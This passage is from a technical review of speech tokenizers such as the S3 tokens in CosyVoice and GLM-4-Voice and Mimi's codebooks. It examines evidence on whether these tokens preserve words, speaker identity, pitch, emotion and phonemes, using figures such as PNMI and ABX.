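Du, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *CosyVoice*, built the S3 tokenizer (short for "supervised semantic speech") for a text-to-speech system at Alibaba. The recipe has four steps:

1. Take a trained speech recognizer. Theirs was SenseVoice-Large, whose encoder reads a spectrogram and whose decoder writes text.
2. Cut the encoder after its sixth layer and insert a vector quantizer with one codebook of 4,096 entries. The later layers now receive only a codeword for each frame.
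3. Train the whole model on transcription again, so that the codewords come to carry what the later layers need.
4. Discard everything after the quantizer. The first six layers and the codebook form the tokenizer, which gives one token per frame.

Guo and colleagues list this tokenizer at 50 tokens per second. Each token takes 12 bits, so the bitrate is 600 bits per second, about half of Mimi's.

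The tokens come from the sixth layer, in the middle of the recognizer, before it has finished identifying the words. They can therefore hold anything that layer still represents. Guo and colleagues argue that such tokens preserve more paralinguistic information (how someone says something) than a transcript would. The choice of layer probably matters a good deal, but the CosyVoice team left that and the choice of codebook size for future work.

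Zeng, Du and colleagues (2024) used the same recipe in *GLM-4-Voice*, a spoken chatbot from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. They added a layer to Whisper that averages neighbouring frames, which lowers the rate to 12.5 tokens per second, and changed the encoder so that it could process speech as it arrives. The bitrate is 175 bits per second, or 14 bits per token, which implies a codebook of 2^14 = 16,384 entries. The same developer's *GLM-TTS Technical Report* (2025) gives the size as 16k. Mimi runs at the same frame rate but uses six times as many bits.

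### Finite scalar quantization

A learned codebook can leave many of its entries unused. Du, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CosyVoice 2*, found that a 4,096-entry codebook inside SenseVoice used only 963 of them. Zeng and colleagues dealt with this problem by moving rarely used codewords to the positions of randomly chosen latents. The CosyVoice team switched to finite scalar quantization (FSQ), which has no learned codewords at all. It projects each latent down to a few numbers and rounds each number to an integer:

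```
h_bar = ROUND( Proj_down(h) )      D integers, each from -K to K
token = sum over j of  (h_bar[j] + K) × (2K + 1)^j      j = 0 ... D-1
```

Adding K makes the integers run from 0 to 2K, so they can serve as digits in base 2K + 1, and the token is the number they form.

With D = 2 and K = 1, there are nine possible tokens. If the projection gives (0.8, −0.3), rounding gives (1, 0), the digits are 2 and 1, and the token is 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5. Token 8 stands for (1, 1), one step away from token 5. Token 6 is closer in number but stands for (−1, 1), which is much further away. The digits are therefore a better guide to similarity than the token number, and a researcher could probe them one at a time, which isn't possible with an ordinary codebook because its tokens have no such digits.

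CosyVoice 2 has 6,561 possible tokens, the number of combinations of eight three-valued digits (3^8). Its developers found that all of them were used. The tokenizer produces 25 tokens per second, so its bitrate is at most 317 bits per second.

*CosyVoice 3* (Du, Gao and colleagues, 2025) kept FSQ and the 25 Hz rate but changed the training. It placed the quantizer after 12 layers of the speech encoder of MinMo, a language model for understanding speech, and trained on several tasks at once. Of the 530,000 hours of training data, 365,000 were for transcription, 85,000 for identifying the language, 48,000 for recognizing emotion, 21,000 for detecting sounds and 11,000 for analysing the speaker. The tokens are therefore no longer trained only for speech recognition, and the training now rewards keeping some information about emotion and the speaker.

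### Recognition before and after quantization

The simplest test of whether tokens keep the words is to compare the recognizer's errors with and without the quantizer. The CosyVoice paper first makes this comparison with a small model trained from scratch on LibriSpeech. Adding the quantizer raised the model's word error rate only slightly, from 2.89% to 3.18% on the easier test set and from 6.57% to 7.56% on the harder one.

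The loss in accuracy was larger for some of the large multilingual models. The CosyVoice 3 paper gives these error rates, counted in words for English and characters for Chinese. Common Voice and FLEURS are multilingual collections of read speech.

| Model | Common Voice, English | Common Voice, Chinese | FLEURS, English | FLEURS, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SenseVoice, no quantizer | 7.70% | 8.67% | 4.57% | 6.98% |
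| SenseVoice, 4,096 codewords | 18.26% | 11.56% | 7.65% | 5.03% |
| SenseVoice, FSQ (CosyVoice 2) | 10.67% | 7.29% | 6.58% | 4.43% |
| MinMo, no quantizer | 7.36% | 8.56% | 4.43% | 6.71% |
| MinMo, FSQ (CosyVoice 3) | 11.36% | 9.21% | 4.46% | 3.35% |

FSQ did better than the learned codebook on all four tests. It still raised errors on Common Voice English by about 40% in SenseVoice and by more than half in MinMo.

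On FLEURS Chinese, however, every model with a quantizer beat the model without one. A quantizer can only remove information, so the improvement must come from the extra training that each model received along with its quantizer. The CosyVoice 3 paper attributes MinMo's improvement on that test to the narrower choice of training tasks. The differences in the table therefore combine the loss from quantization with the gain from training, and the loss could be larger than they suggest.

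GLM-4-Voice's results have the same problem. Whisper had error rates of 2.50% on clean LibriSpeech and 9.31% on AISHELL-1, a Chinese corpus, while the quantized version had 2.10% and 3.02%. It is fairer to compare versions of the tokenizer that Zeng and colleagues trained at different rates. Going from 50 tokens per second to 12.5 cut the bitrate from 600 to 175 bits per second. The error rate rose from 1.85% to 2.10% on clean LibriSpeech and from 3.78% to 4.90% on its harder part, so transcribing read English evidently doesn't take many bits.

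Preserving what was said does take suitable training data. *GLM-TTS Technical Report* gives the error rates of GLM-4-Voice's tokenizer on regional Chinese speech: 47% for Cantonese, 54% for Sichuan dialect and 72% for Shanghai dialect. A new tokenizer lowered these to 7%, 24% and 19%. Its developers had added dialect recordings, but they had also doubled the token rate and the codebook size and let the encoder use later audio, so it is unknown how much each change contributed. The old tokens may still have contained the information needed to recognize the dialects, because the errors could have come from the layers that process the tokens, which had not learned the dialects well. CosyVoice 2's developers report that their tokenizer, trained only on Chinese and English, can also be used to synthesize Japanese and Korean. Guo and colleagues consider it unclear how far this extends to other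 languages.

### Where the voice in the output comes from

The tokenizer comes with no decoder for turning tokens into sound, so developers train a separate generative model for that. In the CosyVoice systems, a flow-matching model gradually turns random noise into a spectrogram, and another network turns the spectrogram into a waveform. During training, the developers mix noise x_0 with a real spectrogram x_1 and have a network predict the direction from one to the other:

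```
x_t    = (1 - t) × x_0 + t × x_1      t between 0 and 1
target = x_1 - x_0
```

The network receives the mixture, the value of t, the sequence of speech tokens, a speaker embedding and a spectrogram with most of its frames hidden. The speaker embedding is a vector that a separate voice-recognition model computes to summarize who is talking. After training, the spectrogram's visible frames come from a recording of the voice to imitate. CosyVoice 2 takes ten steps to get from noise to the finished spectrogram.

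The decoder therefore has two sources for the voice besides the tokens, so even an accurate copy of the speaker does not show that the tokens carried the voice. With Mimi's decoder, a natural-sounding result was already weak evidence of what the tokens carried. *LM-SPT* (2025) notes that such tokens typically depend on powerful generative decoders, often with an extra prompt to set the timbre.

In the first CosyVoice paper, the team trained a text-to-speech system on HuBERT's cluster tokens and then on S3 tokens, with the rest of the design unchanged. Switching to S3 tokens lowered the word error rate from 7.41% to 5.05%, while speaker similarity stayed at 67.85. The team concluded that the choice of speech tokens has a negligible effect on the voice.

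Later results from the same group show that this doesn't hold for all tokens. In the CosyVoice 3 paper, Du and colleagues trained the system with five tokenizers on 3,000 hours of speech. Speaker similarity in English ranged from 0.26 with tokens from w2v-BERT 2.0 to 0.61 with their own. They think w2v-BERT's tokens contain acoustic detail that interferes with the voice from the reference recording. If so, a high similarity score suggests that the tokens themselves contain little information about the voice, though one would naturally assume they contain a lot.

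GLM-4-Voice has a similar decoder, and Zeng and colleagues finished its training on recordings of a single speaker. When they compared speech rebuilt from their tokens with speech rebuilt by Mimi, the share of wrong words was almost the same (8.43% for GLM-4-Voice and 8.36% for Mimi). GLM-4-Voice scored higher on MOSNet, a program that estimates how listeners would rate the sound (3.39 compared with 2.89), but lower on ViSQOL, which scores similarity to the original (2.52 compared with 2.82). One would expect this combination from a decoder that fills in plausible detail.

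*The Evolving Bottleneck in Speech Generation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS, the latest system in the CosyVoice line, which uses 59,049 possible tokens at 12.5 Hz. Its language model still predicts tokens, but the decoder now receives the language model's continuous internal states instead of the tokens, so even a complete account of the tokens would leave out part of what determines the sound.

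### Is the speaker still in the tokens?

The CosyVoice 2 team says, based on two tests, that its tokenizer separates speech from the speaker's identity. The team first took 100 recordings from each of three speakers and plotted the encoder's outputs with t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional vectors as points on a plane. The three speakers' outputs had visibly different distributions before quantization and nearly identical ones afterwards. The team then trained a classifier to identify the speaker. The classifier learned from the unquantized outputs, but training on the quantized ones did not converge, which the team calls proof that the tokenizer removes speaker information.

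The result suggests that speaker identity is much harder to extract after quantization, but "proof" is too strong a word. Three speakers are very few, and a t-SNE plot can hide differences that a classifier would find. The classifier's failure to converge is, like any failed probe, weak evidence that the information is gone.

*CosyVoice 3* has the most detailed figures. The team tested MinMo with and without the quantizer on AIR-Bench, a benchmark for models that understand audio:

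| Task | MinMo | MinMo with FSQ |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| Gender | 84.8% | 72.8% |
| Age | 70.1% | 41.8% |
| Emotion | 62.4% | 68.4% |
| Vocal sounds, such as coughs | 90.7% | 61.3% |
| Questions about sounds | 59.1% | 57.7% |

Du and colleagues say the two models perform comparably, which is true for language and for questions about sounds, but accuracy fell by 12 points for gender and by almost 30 for age and vocal sounds. Accuracy for gender was still 72.8%, well above the 50% expected from guessing between two equally common answers, so the tokens do contain some information about the speaker.

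As with transcription, these scores reflect retraining as well as quantization. The quantizer can't have improved emotion recognition, so the six-point rise must come from the training, which included 48,000 hours of emotion data. Some of the losses might likewise come from the model forgetting tasks it had less training on. The team did not run the same tests on a version trained only to transcribe, so we can't tell whether the extra tasks are why the tokens kept information about emotion.

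In *Phonological Tokenizer*, Onda, Futami and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the training goal, though on a different kind of token. They clustered the outputs of a late layer of WavLM into 2,000 tokens, then retrained the encoder and clusters together on 44 hours of speech. They trained one version only to transcribe speech, another only to resynthesize it, and a third to do both, with most of the weight on transcription. They then tested how well new classifiers could identify the speaker in VoxCeleb1 recordings and the emotion in RAVDESS, where actors say the same sentences with different emotions. The last column gives the correlation between the original pitch and the pitch after conversion to another voice.

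| Training | Speaker identified | Emotion identified | Pitch correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (WavLM clusters) | 27.7% | 41.7% | 0.371 |
| Transcription only | 20.6% | 41.7% | 0.385 |
| Resynthesis only | 49.0% | 40.0% | 0.484 |
| Both | 29.5% | 51.7% | 0.456 |

Training on transcription alone removed some speaker information but far from all of it. Speakers were identified correctly in a fifth of cases, which is much better than chance because VoxCeleb1 has over a thousand speakers. The training left information about emotion and pitch roughly unchanged. Onda and colleagues started from clusters that had already lost much of the detail, so we can't tell from this test how much a recognition-trained tokenizer loses when it starts from a richer signal.

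### Emotion and pitch

Emotion scores can mislead because the words often reveal the emotion. In CosyVoice 3's tests of synthesized speech, a classifier labeled 64% of the larger model's "sad" clips as sad and 72% of its "angry" clips as angry when the text matched the target emotion, but only 44% and 48% when the text was unrelated to it. An emotion score on ordinary recordings could therefore reflect only the words that the tokens preserve. RAVDESS avoids this problem by using the same sentences for every emotion.

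Text-like tokens can also carry emotion. *Is Text All You Need?* (2026) studies a speech model that represents audio with entries from a text vocabulary rather than with an S3-type tokenizer. A simple probe given only how often each of the 1,000 most common entries occurred in a recording identified the emotion in 63.3% of cases, compared with 57.6% for a probe on Whisper's averaged continuous outputs and 23.7% for always choosing the most common emotion. Words for emotions almost never appeared among the entries, so the model had evidently used unrelated pieces of words to encode how the person spoke.

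Guo and colleagues, who did not develop S3 tokens, tested directly whether the tokens keep pitch. They trained the same type of decoder on several kinds of token and tested it on 500 recordings from speakers who were not in its training data. In one experiment, they rebuilt each recording with the original as the voice reference. They warn that information can leak from the reference in this setup, so the speaker similarity of 0.944 for S3 tokens is weak evidence that the tokens themselves encode the speaker's voice. In the other experiment, they used a different person's voice as the reference, so if the pitch of the result still rises and falls with the source recording, that information must have come through the tokens.

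| Tokens | Pitch error, same voice | Pitch correlation with the source, new voice | Similarity to the new voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| S3 (50 Hz) | 4.25% | 0.687 | 0.868 |
| HuBERT clusters, layer 24 | 15.65% | 0.375 | 0.876 |
| WavLM clusters, layer 24 | 17.94% | 0.374 | 0.872 |
| wav2vec 2.0 clusters, layer 14 | 9.57% | 0.492 | 0.880 |
| wav2vec 2.0, quantizer before the Transformer | 2.92% | 0.759 | 0.814 |

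S3 tokens preserved the pitch contour much better than HuBERT's or WavLM's clusters, at almost the same bitrate. Guo and colleagues point out that the pitch correlation would be high but meaningless if the conversion had left the old voice in place. S3's similarity to the new voice is about the same as HuBERT's, so this doesn't explain its better result. Codecs trained to rebuild the waveform are still more accurate. Mimi, for example, had a pitch error of 1.68% in the same-voice experiment, without using a reference recording.

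This result is evidence against the idea that the tokens hold only text-like content, but it doesn't show that training on transcription preserved the pitch. In Onda and colleagues' experiment, the same kind of training barely changed the pitch correlation. The quantizer's depth in the network is a likelier explanation. The S3 quantizer comes after only six layers, and in Guo and colleagues' comparison of two versions of wav2vec 2.0, the one with tokens from earlier in the network kept more pitch and somewhat more of the original speaker's voice. Language could also contribute. Mandarin uses pitch to tell words apart, so representing pitch would help a recognizer trained largely on Chinese. Nobody seems to have varied the depth or the language while holding the rest of an S3 tokenizer constant.

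The developers' design choices also imply that the tokens keep some prosody. CosyVoice 2 gives its language model the speech tokens of a reference recording to imitate the speaker's accent, prosody and emotion, which could only work if the tokens carry that information. The first CosyVoice omits these tokens when the reference is in a different language from the output, because they would bring that language's prosody with them.

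Several other groups treat the tokens as incomplete. *Preserving Prosody in Speaker Anonymization* (2026) says CosyVoice 2's tokens do not explicitly encode prosody, so it feeds pitch and timing features to the decoder. *Optimality of FSQ Tokens for Continuous Diffusion for Categorical Data* (2026) says the tokens are not guaranteed to contain the speaker's timbre. Both statements describe how the tokenizer was trained and are not measurements of what the tokens contain.

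The developers have also tried to strengthen the pitch information. Adding a pitch loss to the training of CosyVoice 2's tokenizer lowered the error rate of the synthesized speech from 1.45% to 1.19% in Chinese and from 2.57% to 2.40% in English. The team reported no measure of prosody for this version, so the gain shows only that the extra training made the words clearer. GLM-TTS added a pitch estimator to its tokenizer to improve prosody, along with several other changes.

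Guo and colleagues tested only the first S3 tokenizer, which has 4,096 codewords at 50 Hz. Almost all the measurements of what the tokens retain come from Alibaba for the FSQ versions in CosyVoice 2 and 3, and from Zhipu AI for GLM-4-Voice's tokenizer. Chen and colleagues, who work at Alibaba, list probes for leaked speaker information among the tests that future systems should report.

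## Do "semantic" tokens encode meanings, words or speech sounds?

In *Speech Codec Probing from Semantic and Phonetic Perspectives* (2026), Shi, Zeng and colleagues used word pairs to test whether four codecs encode meaning or sound. If Mimi's codebook 0 encoded meaning, for example, its vectors for "big" and "large" would be similar, whereas if it encoded sound, "accept" and "except" would have similar vectors. Two of the other codecs, EnCodec and DAC, are trained only to reconstruct audio, while Mimi's training adds distillation from WavLM. The fourth, which the paper calls MiMo, is the tokenizer of Xiaomi's speech model MiMo-Audio and is trained both to reconstruct audio and to support transcription.

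### Synonyms and near-homophones

Choi, Pasad and colleagues devised the test for self-supervised speech encoders in *Self-Supervised Speech Representations are More Phonetic than Semantic* (2024). It has four steps:

1. Cut single words out of LibriSpeech recordings, using an automatic aligner to find where each word starts and ends.
2. Collect synonyms from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning.
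3. Collect near-homophones. The distance between two words is the number of sounds one must add, drop or change to turn one into the other, divided by the number of sounds in the longer word. "Bread" becomes "braids" with a new vowel and an extra /z/, so the distance is 2/5 = 0.4, which is the limit for a near-homophone.
4. Measure how far apart the two words' vectors are, and compare this with the result for random pairs.

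For the codecs, Shi and colleagues repeated the measurement at each codebook, using the sum of the codewords up to that codebook. The decoder receives this sum in partial decoding.

All four codecs preserved far more phonetic than semantic structure. From the early or middle codebooks onwards, synonyms in EnCodec and DAC were often no closer together than random word pairs. Mimi's result is unsurprising given its teacher, WavLM. Choi and colleagues had found near-homophones closer together than synonyms at every layer of six encoders, including a large version of WavLM. Synonyms in those encoders were still somewhat closer than random pairs, so the encoders captured a little meaning.

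The comparison favors sound over meaning because near-homophones were selected more strictly than synonyms. Choi and colleagues set the limit of 0.4 so that only about one in a thousand random word pairs would qualify as near-homophones. They set no such limit for synonyms, and one WordNet group includes "learn", "study", "read" and "take".

The test also measures distance between tokens, which doesn't show all the information they carry. The spelling of "dog" is close to "dig" and far from "puppy", yet readers easily get the meaning from the letters. Choi and colleagues make a similar point about encoders, which can hold information that distances don't reveal. The result rules out the idea that similar tokens have similar meanings, but a language model could still learn what the words mean from their tokens.

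High scores on "understanding" benchmarks don't show that the tokens encode meanings either, because a system may be able to achieve them by recognizing words alone. Fluent Speech Commands tests whether a system can identify which of 31 commands a speaker intends, and self-supervised encoders exceed 99% accuracy on it. Choi and colleagues got 100% with a decision tree that received only a count of each word in the sentence, with no information about what any word meant.

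### Comparison with the vocal tract

Near-homophones are also acoustically similar, so Shi and colleagues tested whether the codecs encode how people produce speech. They used recordings of American English speakers in an MRI scanner that imaged the vocal tract in profile 83 times per second. For each image, they took the airway's width at 120 points between the lips and the larynx. They then used a form of canonical correlation analysis, which finds weighted combinations of the codec's numbers that rise and fall with weighted combinations of the widths.

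The correlation fell with each added codebook in EnCodec and DAC, but rose in Mimi and MiMo. Shi and colleagues also analysed Mimi's codebook 0 separately from its acoustic codebooks. Codebook 0 contained a good deal of phonetic information, which they attribute to WavLM, but the acoustic codebooks accumulated a substantial amount without WavLM. One would expect this from Mimi's parallel design.

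Shi and colleagues conclude that the phonetic structure reflects how speech is produced. But the shape of the vocal tract largely determines the sound of speech, so a plain spectrogram would also correlate with the MRI measurements. They don't report a comparison with spectrograms, so the experiment can't separate articulation from acoustic similarity. It is more useful as evidence of where Mimi encodes speech sounds.

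### Alignment with text

Their third test compared speech with text in the language models that use Mimi and MiMo. They computed centered kernel alignment (CKA) between the vectors for spoken words and those for the same written words, taken before the model's main layers process them. CKA compares the similarities between words in the spoken vectors with those in the written vectors. It is 1 if the two patterns of similarity match and near 0 if they are unrelated.

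Mimi scored 0.329 and MiMo 0.122. Some of that agreement is due to chance, so Shi and colleagues also matched spoken words with the wrong written ones and scored those pairs. The real pairs scored only 0.087 higher than the mismatched ones for Mimi and 0.054 higher for MiMo. Shi and colleagues think Mimi's raw score is larger because its vectors vary in relatively few directions, which makes chance agreement more likely.

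MiMo's result is more interesting because its training includes transcription. *Entropy-based Coarse and Compressed Semantic Speech Representation Learning* (2025) describes supervised tokenizers such as S3 as a more explicit way to extract semantic tokens. For MiMo at least, supervision did not make the speech vectors resemble text. Shi and colleagues did not test S3. The scores also cover only the language model's input, and its later layers may well bring speech and text closer together.

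### The dispute over the name

Many researchers accept that "semantic" is misleading, but they haven't agreed on a replacement. The survey *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (2025) uses "phonetic tokens" throughout, because the tokens resemble phonetic units and typically carry no semantic content. Har-Tuv, Tal and Adi (2025), in *PAST*, treat "phonetic" and "semantic" as synonyms.

Other papers still use the word "semantic" when their evidence is about speech sounds. *Codec Does Matter* (2024), which introduced X-Codec, uses ABX error rates to support a claim of better semantic understanding. *WavChat* (2024), another survey, says distillation enriches Mimi's codebook 0 with semantic information, but the improvement it cites is in telling speech sounds apart.

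The old term "semantic" has a practical basis. Défossez and colleagues explain that audio language models need such tokens to produce intelligible speech when they have no text to guide them. Saloev, Ballier and Pacquetet (2026), in *Probing the phon\*, representations of the Mimi codebooks*, use "semantic" in this sense, for tokens that stay stable when the acoustics vary and that a language model can predict easily.

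Linguists distinguish the phonetic level, which describes sounds as people produce them, from the phonemic level, which describes the contrasts that tell words apart. The /p/ in "pin" comes with a puff of air and the /p/ in "spin" does not. Phonetically these are two sounds, called allophones, but in English they belong to one phoneme. *Probing self-supervised speech models for phonetic and phonemic information* (2023) criticizes earlier work on speech encoders for neglecting this distinction.

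### Words as sequences of tokens

Most words take several Mimi tokens. *Kanade* (2026), which introduces a newer tokenizer, tested whether a language model could learn words from such sequences. It trained the same small model on tokens from each of several tokenizers, using only codebook 0 when a tokenizer had more than one codebook. One test measured how often the model rated a real word as more probable than an invented one, and another did the same with grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Guessing would score 50% on both.

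| Tokens | Real or invented word | Grammatical or not |
|---|---|---|
| SpeechTokenizer, codebook 0 | 71.0% | 52.1% |
| k-means clusters, 12.5 Hz | 69.8% | 54.0% |
| Mimi, codebook 0 | 68.3% | 53.7% |
| WavTokenizer | 52.7% | 50.8% |

A language model trained on tokens from WavTokenizer, a codec without a speech teacher, barely learned to recognize words. With distilled or clustered tokens, the model learned a fair number of words but hardly any grammar. It had only 85 million parameters and was trained only on LibriSpeech, so a larger model might do better. As with letters, the model has to learn words from how the tokens combine.

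### Counting tokens against phonemes

PNMI, the share of uncertainty about the speech sound that the token removes, is the usual way to measure how closely tokens match speech sounds. Suppose a recording has 100 frames, half of them /s/ and half /a/, and that the frames have these tokens:

| Token | Frames of /s/ | Frames of /a/ |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 20 | 0 |
| 52 | 20 | 0 |
| 301 | 0 | 20 |
| 688 | 0 | 20 |
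| 944 | 10 | 10 |

Before seeing the token, the uncertainty about the sound is 1 bit. Four of the tokens remove all of it. Token 944 removes none, and it covers 20 of the 100 frames, so the average remaining uncertainty is 0.2 bits:

```
PNMI = 1 - H(sound | token) / H(sound) = 1 - 0.2 / 1 = 0.8
```

Predicting the token from the sound is harder. A frame of /s/ can have token 17, 52 or 944, with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The entropy is 1.52 bits, the same as for about 2.9 (2^1.52) equally likely tokens. A codebook can therefore have a high PNMI even though each sound has several tokens.

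Saloev and colleagues found this pattern in Mimi. They used the two sentences that all 630 American speakers in TIMIT read. To line the speakers up in time, they kept only recordings of the most common length for each sentence, which was 42 frames for the first (58 speakers) and 35 for the second (55 speakers). They located the phonemes with an automatic aligner and labeled each 80 ms frame with the phoneme that filled most of it.

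Codebook 0 had a PNMI of 0.84 for both sentences. When Saloev and colleagues shuffled the tokens, the score fell to 0.22 for the first sentence and 0.29 for the second. The entropy of the tokens given the phoneme was about 2.6 bits, equivalent to roughly six competing tokens per phoneme. They call this concentrated, because dividing 2,048 tokens among some 25 phonemes would give each phoneme 82. But only a small part of the codebook seems to occur in their data. They report nearly 200 tokens with an entropy below 2 bits, and the average was so low that there can't have been many others. Dividing about 200 tokens among 25 phonemes would give each phoneme eight, so six is only slightly concentrated.

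They also tested whether a phoneme keeps the same tokens in both sentences, using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 0.693 (ln 2) when they share no tokens. For the 15 phonemes that occur in both sentences, the average was 0.61. Pooling the tokens and splitting them at random 1,000 times gave an average of 0.14. The difference was statistically significant for 14 of the 15 phonemes.

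From this, Saloev and colleagues infer that codebook 0 encodes allophones, meaning that the variants of a phoneme that occur in different contexts get different tokens. Research on clustered self-supervised tokens has found similar results. *Analysing Discrete Self Supervised Speech Representation for Spoken Language Modeling* (2023) reports that the same phoneme gets different tokens in different contexts. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Self-supervised Discrete Representations of Speech* (2023) describes each phoneme as a distribution over units smaller than phonemes, and finds that vowels spread over more tokens than consonants on average.

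### What two sentences can show

The allophone account is plausible, but the tokens might instead identify places in the sentence, and the data can't distinguish the two explanations. Everyone reads the same words in the same order, so a token for a particular place would also predict the phoneme there. The two sentences are "She had your dark suit in greasy wash water all year" and "Don't ask me to carry an oily rag like that". /g/ occurs only in "greasy" in the first and only in "rag" in the second. Its divergence was 0.693, the maximum, which would happen if codebook 0 had separate tokens for allophones of /g/, for each combination of neighbouring sounds, or for each word.

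The number of tokens per phoneme also seems to depend on how many places the phoneme occurs in. The vowel of "had" occurs once in the first sentence, where its tokens had an entropy of 1.78 bits. In the second sentence, the same vowel occurs in "ask", "rag" and "that", and its tokens had an entropy of 4.68 bits.

Speakers' tokens at the same frame varied with an entropy of about 4 bits, so no single token marks a place. But each place could have its own set of tokens. Mimi's encoder also uses earlier audio, so a token could depend on the preceding words.

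Shuffling the tokens does not control for this, because it breaks their link to position in the sentence as well as to the phoneme. The permutation test has a related weakness. It treats the speakers' tokens as independent observations, so it can show that "greasy" and "rag" differ reliably, but not that the result extends to other words. A better test would find the most likely phoneme for each token in some sentences and check those predictions on others, and TIMIT has plenty of other sentences to use.

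Broader samples already give a lower figure for Mimi. Saloev and colleagues set their 0.84 beside the 0.71 that SpeechTokenizer's designers had reported, while noting that the comparison is only indicative because the datasets differ. *Kanade* has both codecs in one test on TIMIT, and there Mimi comes second:

| Source of the figures | Material from TIMIT | SpeechTokenizer | Mimi | k-means clusters |
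|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechTokenizer's designers | Training set | 0.71 | – | 0.43 (500 clusters) |
| Har-Tuv and colleagues | Test set | 0.72 | – | 0.67 (500 clusters) |
| *Kanade* | Not restricted to two sentences | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.79 (12,800 clusters) |
| Saloev and colleagues | Two sentences | – | 0.84 | – |

The first two rows both use HuBERT with 500 clusters, but their PNMI differs by 0.24, so PNMI depends heavily on details of the set-up. It also depends on the number of tokens. Hsu and colleagues raised HuBERT's PNMI from about 0.57 to 0.69 by going from 100 clusters to 500.

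Rare tokens also inflate PNMI, which may explain the scores of 0.56 to 0.67 that Saloev and colleagues report for Mimi's codebooks 1 to 7. They take these scores as evidence that phoneme information is spread over all eight codebooks, but they give a shuffled baseline only for codebook 0. A token that occurs four times can have at most four different labels, so it leaves at most 2 bits of uncertainty about the phoneme. With 25 equally common phonemes, the initial uncertainty is 4.64 bits, so a codebook whose tokens each occurred four times would score at least 0.57 even with random labels. The first sentence gives 58 × 42 = 2,436 frames, so about 600 distinct tokens would be enough to produce such a score.

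Later codebooks probably do have that many. Ballier and colleagues encoded 1,029 altered versions of one short sentence and found 27 distinct tokens in codebook 0, 163 in codebook 1 and 823 in codebook 7. Chance could therefore account for much or all of the 0.56 to 0.67. Better evidence that the acoustic codebooks encode speech sounds includes the MRI comparison and Volhejn's language model, which produced recognizable words without codebook 0.

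### ABX and the 80 ms frame

The ABX test compares vectors, so it does not depend on how often each token occurs. Its recordings are usually three sounds long, such as "bag" and "beg". In the set-up that *fastabx* (2025) describes, the neighbouring sounds are the same, so only the middle sound should matter.

Saloev and colleagues argue that ABX doesn't suit Mimi. In the two sentences they examined, phonemes lasted 82 and 74 ms on average, close to Mimi's 80 ms frame length, but the standard deviations were over 45 ms and phoneme boundaries rarely coincided with frame boundaries. A sound sequence such as "bag" might fill three Mimi frames. If the vowel starts halfway through a frame, that frame mixes it with the /b/, and the frames may divide the sounds differently in another recording of "bag". HuBERT has about twelve frames for the same sequence, so several will contain only the vowel.

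Ballier and colleagues estimated how often a Mimi frame contains more than one speech sound. They used an automatic phone recognizer to label the audio every 20 ms, which gave four labels per frame. All four labels agreed in 64% of frames, two different labels appeared in 36%, and three or more appeared in under 1%. However, they excluded frames with missing labels, which left only about eight frames per recording, so these percentages may not represent speech in general.

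Mixed frames make an ABX score harder to interpret. A high error rate could mean that the codec fails to distinguish two vowels, or only that the frames mixed the vowels with neighbouring sounds. Mixing is less likely to produce a falsely good score when the neighbouring sounds are the same in both words. PNMI has the same problem with boundaries, since a frame that is 55% vowel and 45% consonant counts as a vowel. Saloev and colleagues expect such errors to average out over many contexts, but their two sentences provide few contexts.

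*Kanade* suggests that halving the frame rate raises the ABX error rate of k-means tokens only slightly. When the test recording came from a different speaker, their error rate was 4.2% at 25 Hz and 5.1% at 12.5 Hz, which is Mimi's frame rate. Tokens this slow can therefore do well on this test, though Mimi's own error rate was 7.8%. SpeechTokenizer's was 4.5%.

Neither ABX nor PNMI reliably shows whether tokens preserve words. Kanade's 12.5 Hz tokens had an ABX error rate of 24.3% and a PNMI of 0.58, both worse than Mimi's, but speech recognizers using Kanade's tokens were the most accurate in the comparison. The Kanade team suspects that its tokens contain other linguistic information that helps identify words, or that distances between their vectors are less meaningful.

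A codec's word error rate can improve while its PNMI gets worse, as Har-Tuv and colleagues found while developing PAST, a codec that learns from labelled speech without a teacher model. When they trained codebook 0 to classify phonemes, PNMI was 0.71 and a recognizer's word error rate was 43%. When they trained it to spell out the transcript, PNMI fell to 0.50 and the word error rate fell to 15%. The comparison isn't perfect, because PNMI used only codebook 0 while the recognizer read all eight codebooks.

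### Matching codec tokens with HuBERT tokens

In *Bringing Interpretability to Neural Audio Codecs*, Sadok, Hauret and Bavu (2025) compared the tokens of four codecs with HuBERT tokens, using 100 HuBERT clusters as a stand-in for linguistic content. They encoded LibriSpeech's clean test set with each codec and counted how often each codec token coincided with each HuBERT token. A codec token that always coincided with the same HuBERT token would have a match of 100%.

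The fourth codec, BigCodec, has a single large codebook and was trained without a speech teacher. On average, its tokens coincided with their most frequent HuBERT token only 8% of the time. In DAC, codebook 0 matched HuBERT best, and later codebooks matched it progressively less. SpeechTokenizer's codebook 0, which was trained to imitate HuBERT, matched it very well, as expected, and its later codebooks also matched it well. Mimi's later codebooks still contained considerable linguistic content by this measure.

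Sadok and colleagues suggest that Mimi's low frame rate may explain part of its result, since each frame spans four HuBERT tokens. They aligned the two sequences by dropping tokens from the longer one, so they compared each Mimi token with only some of the HuBERT tokens it spans. The comparison also favours SpeechTokenizer, because its teacher was HuBERT, while Mimi's was WavLM.

In a later experiment, Sadok and colleagues trained a Transformer to predict the HuBERT tokens from a whole sequence of codec tokens. It was right 82% of the time with SpeechTokenizer and 74% with BigCodec. Despite BigCodec's earlier 8% result, its tokens therefore contained most of the linguistic content, but recovering it required looking at many tokens together.

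## Which codebooks carry the speaker's identity and other traits of the voice?

Early work on speech tokens suggested that semantic tokens carry the words and acoustic tokens carry the speaker's identity. For some of the evidence, Borsos and colleagues had AudioLM generate new acoustic tokens from the semantic tokens of LibriSpeech recordings, then decoded the result into audio. A classifier that could distinguish 291 speakers identified the original speaker in only 3.2% of cases. The same classifier was right every time on recordings that had only been compressed and decoded with SoundStream, so compression did not explain the loss. When AudioLM instead continued a three-second prompt, and so had the prompt's acoustic tokens too, the classifier recognized the speaker in 92.6% of the continuations.

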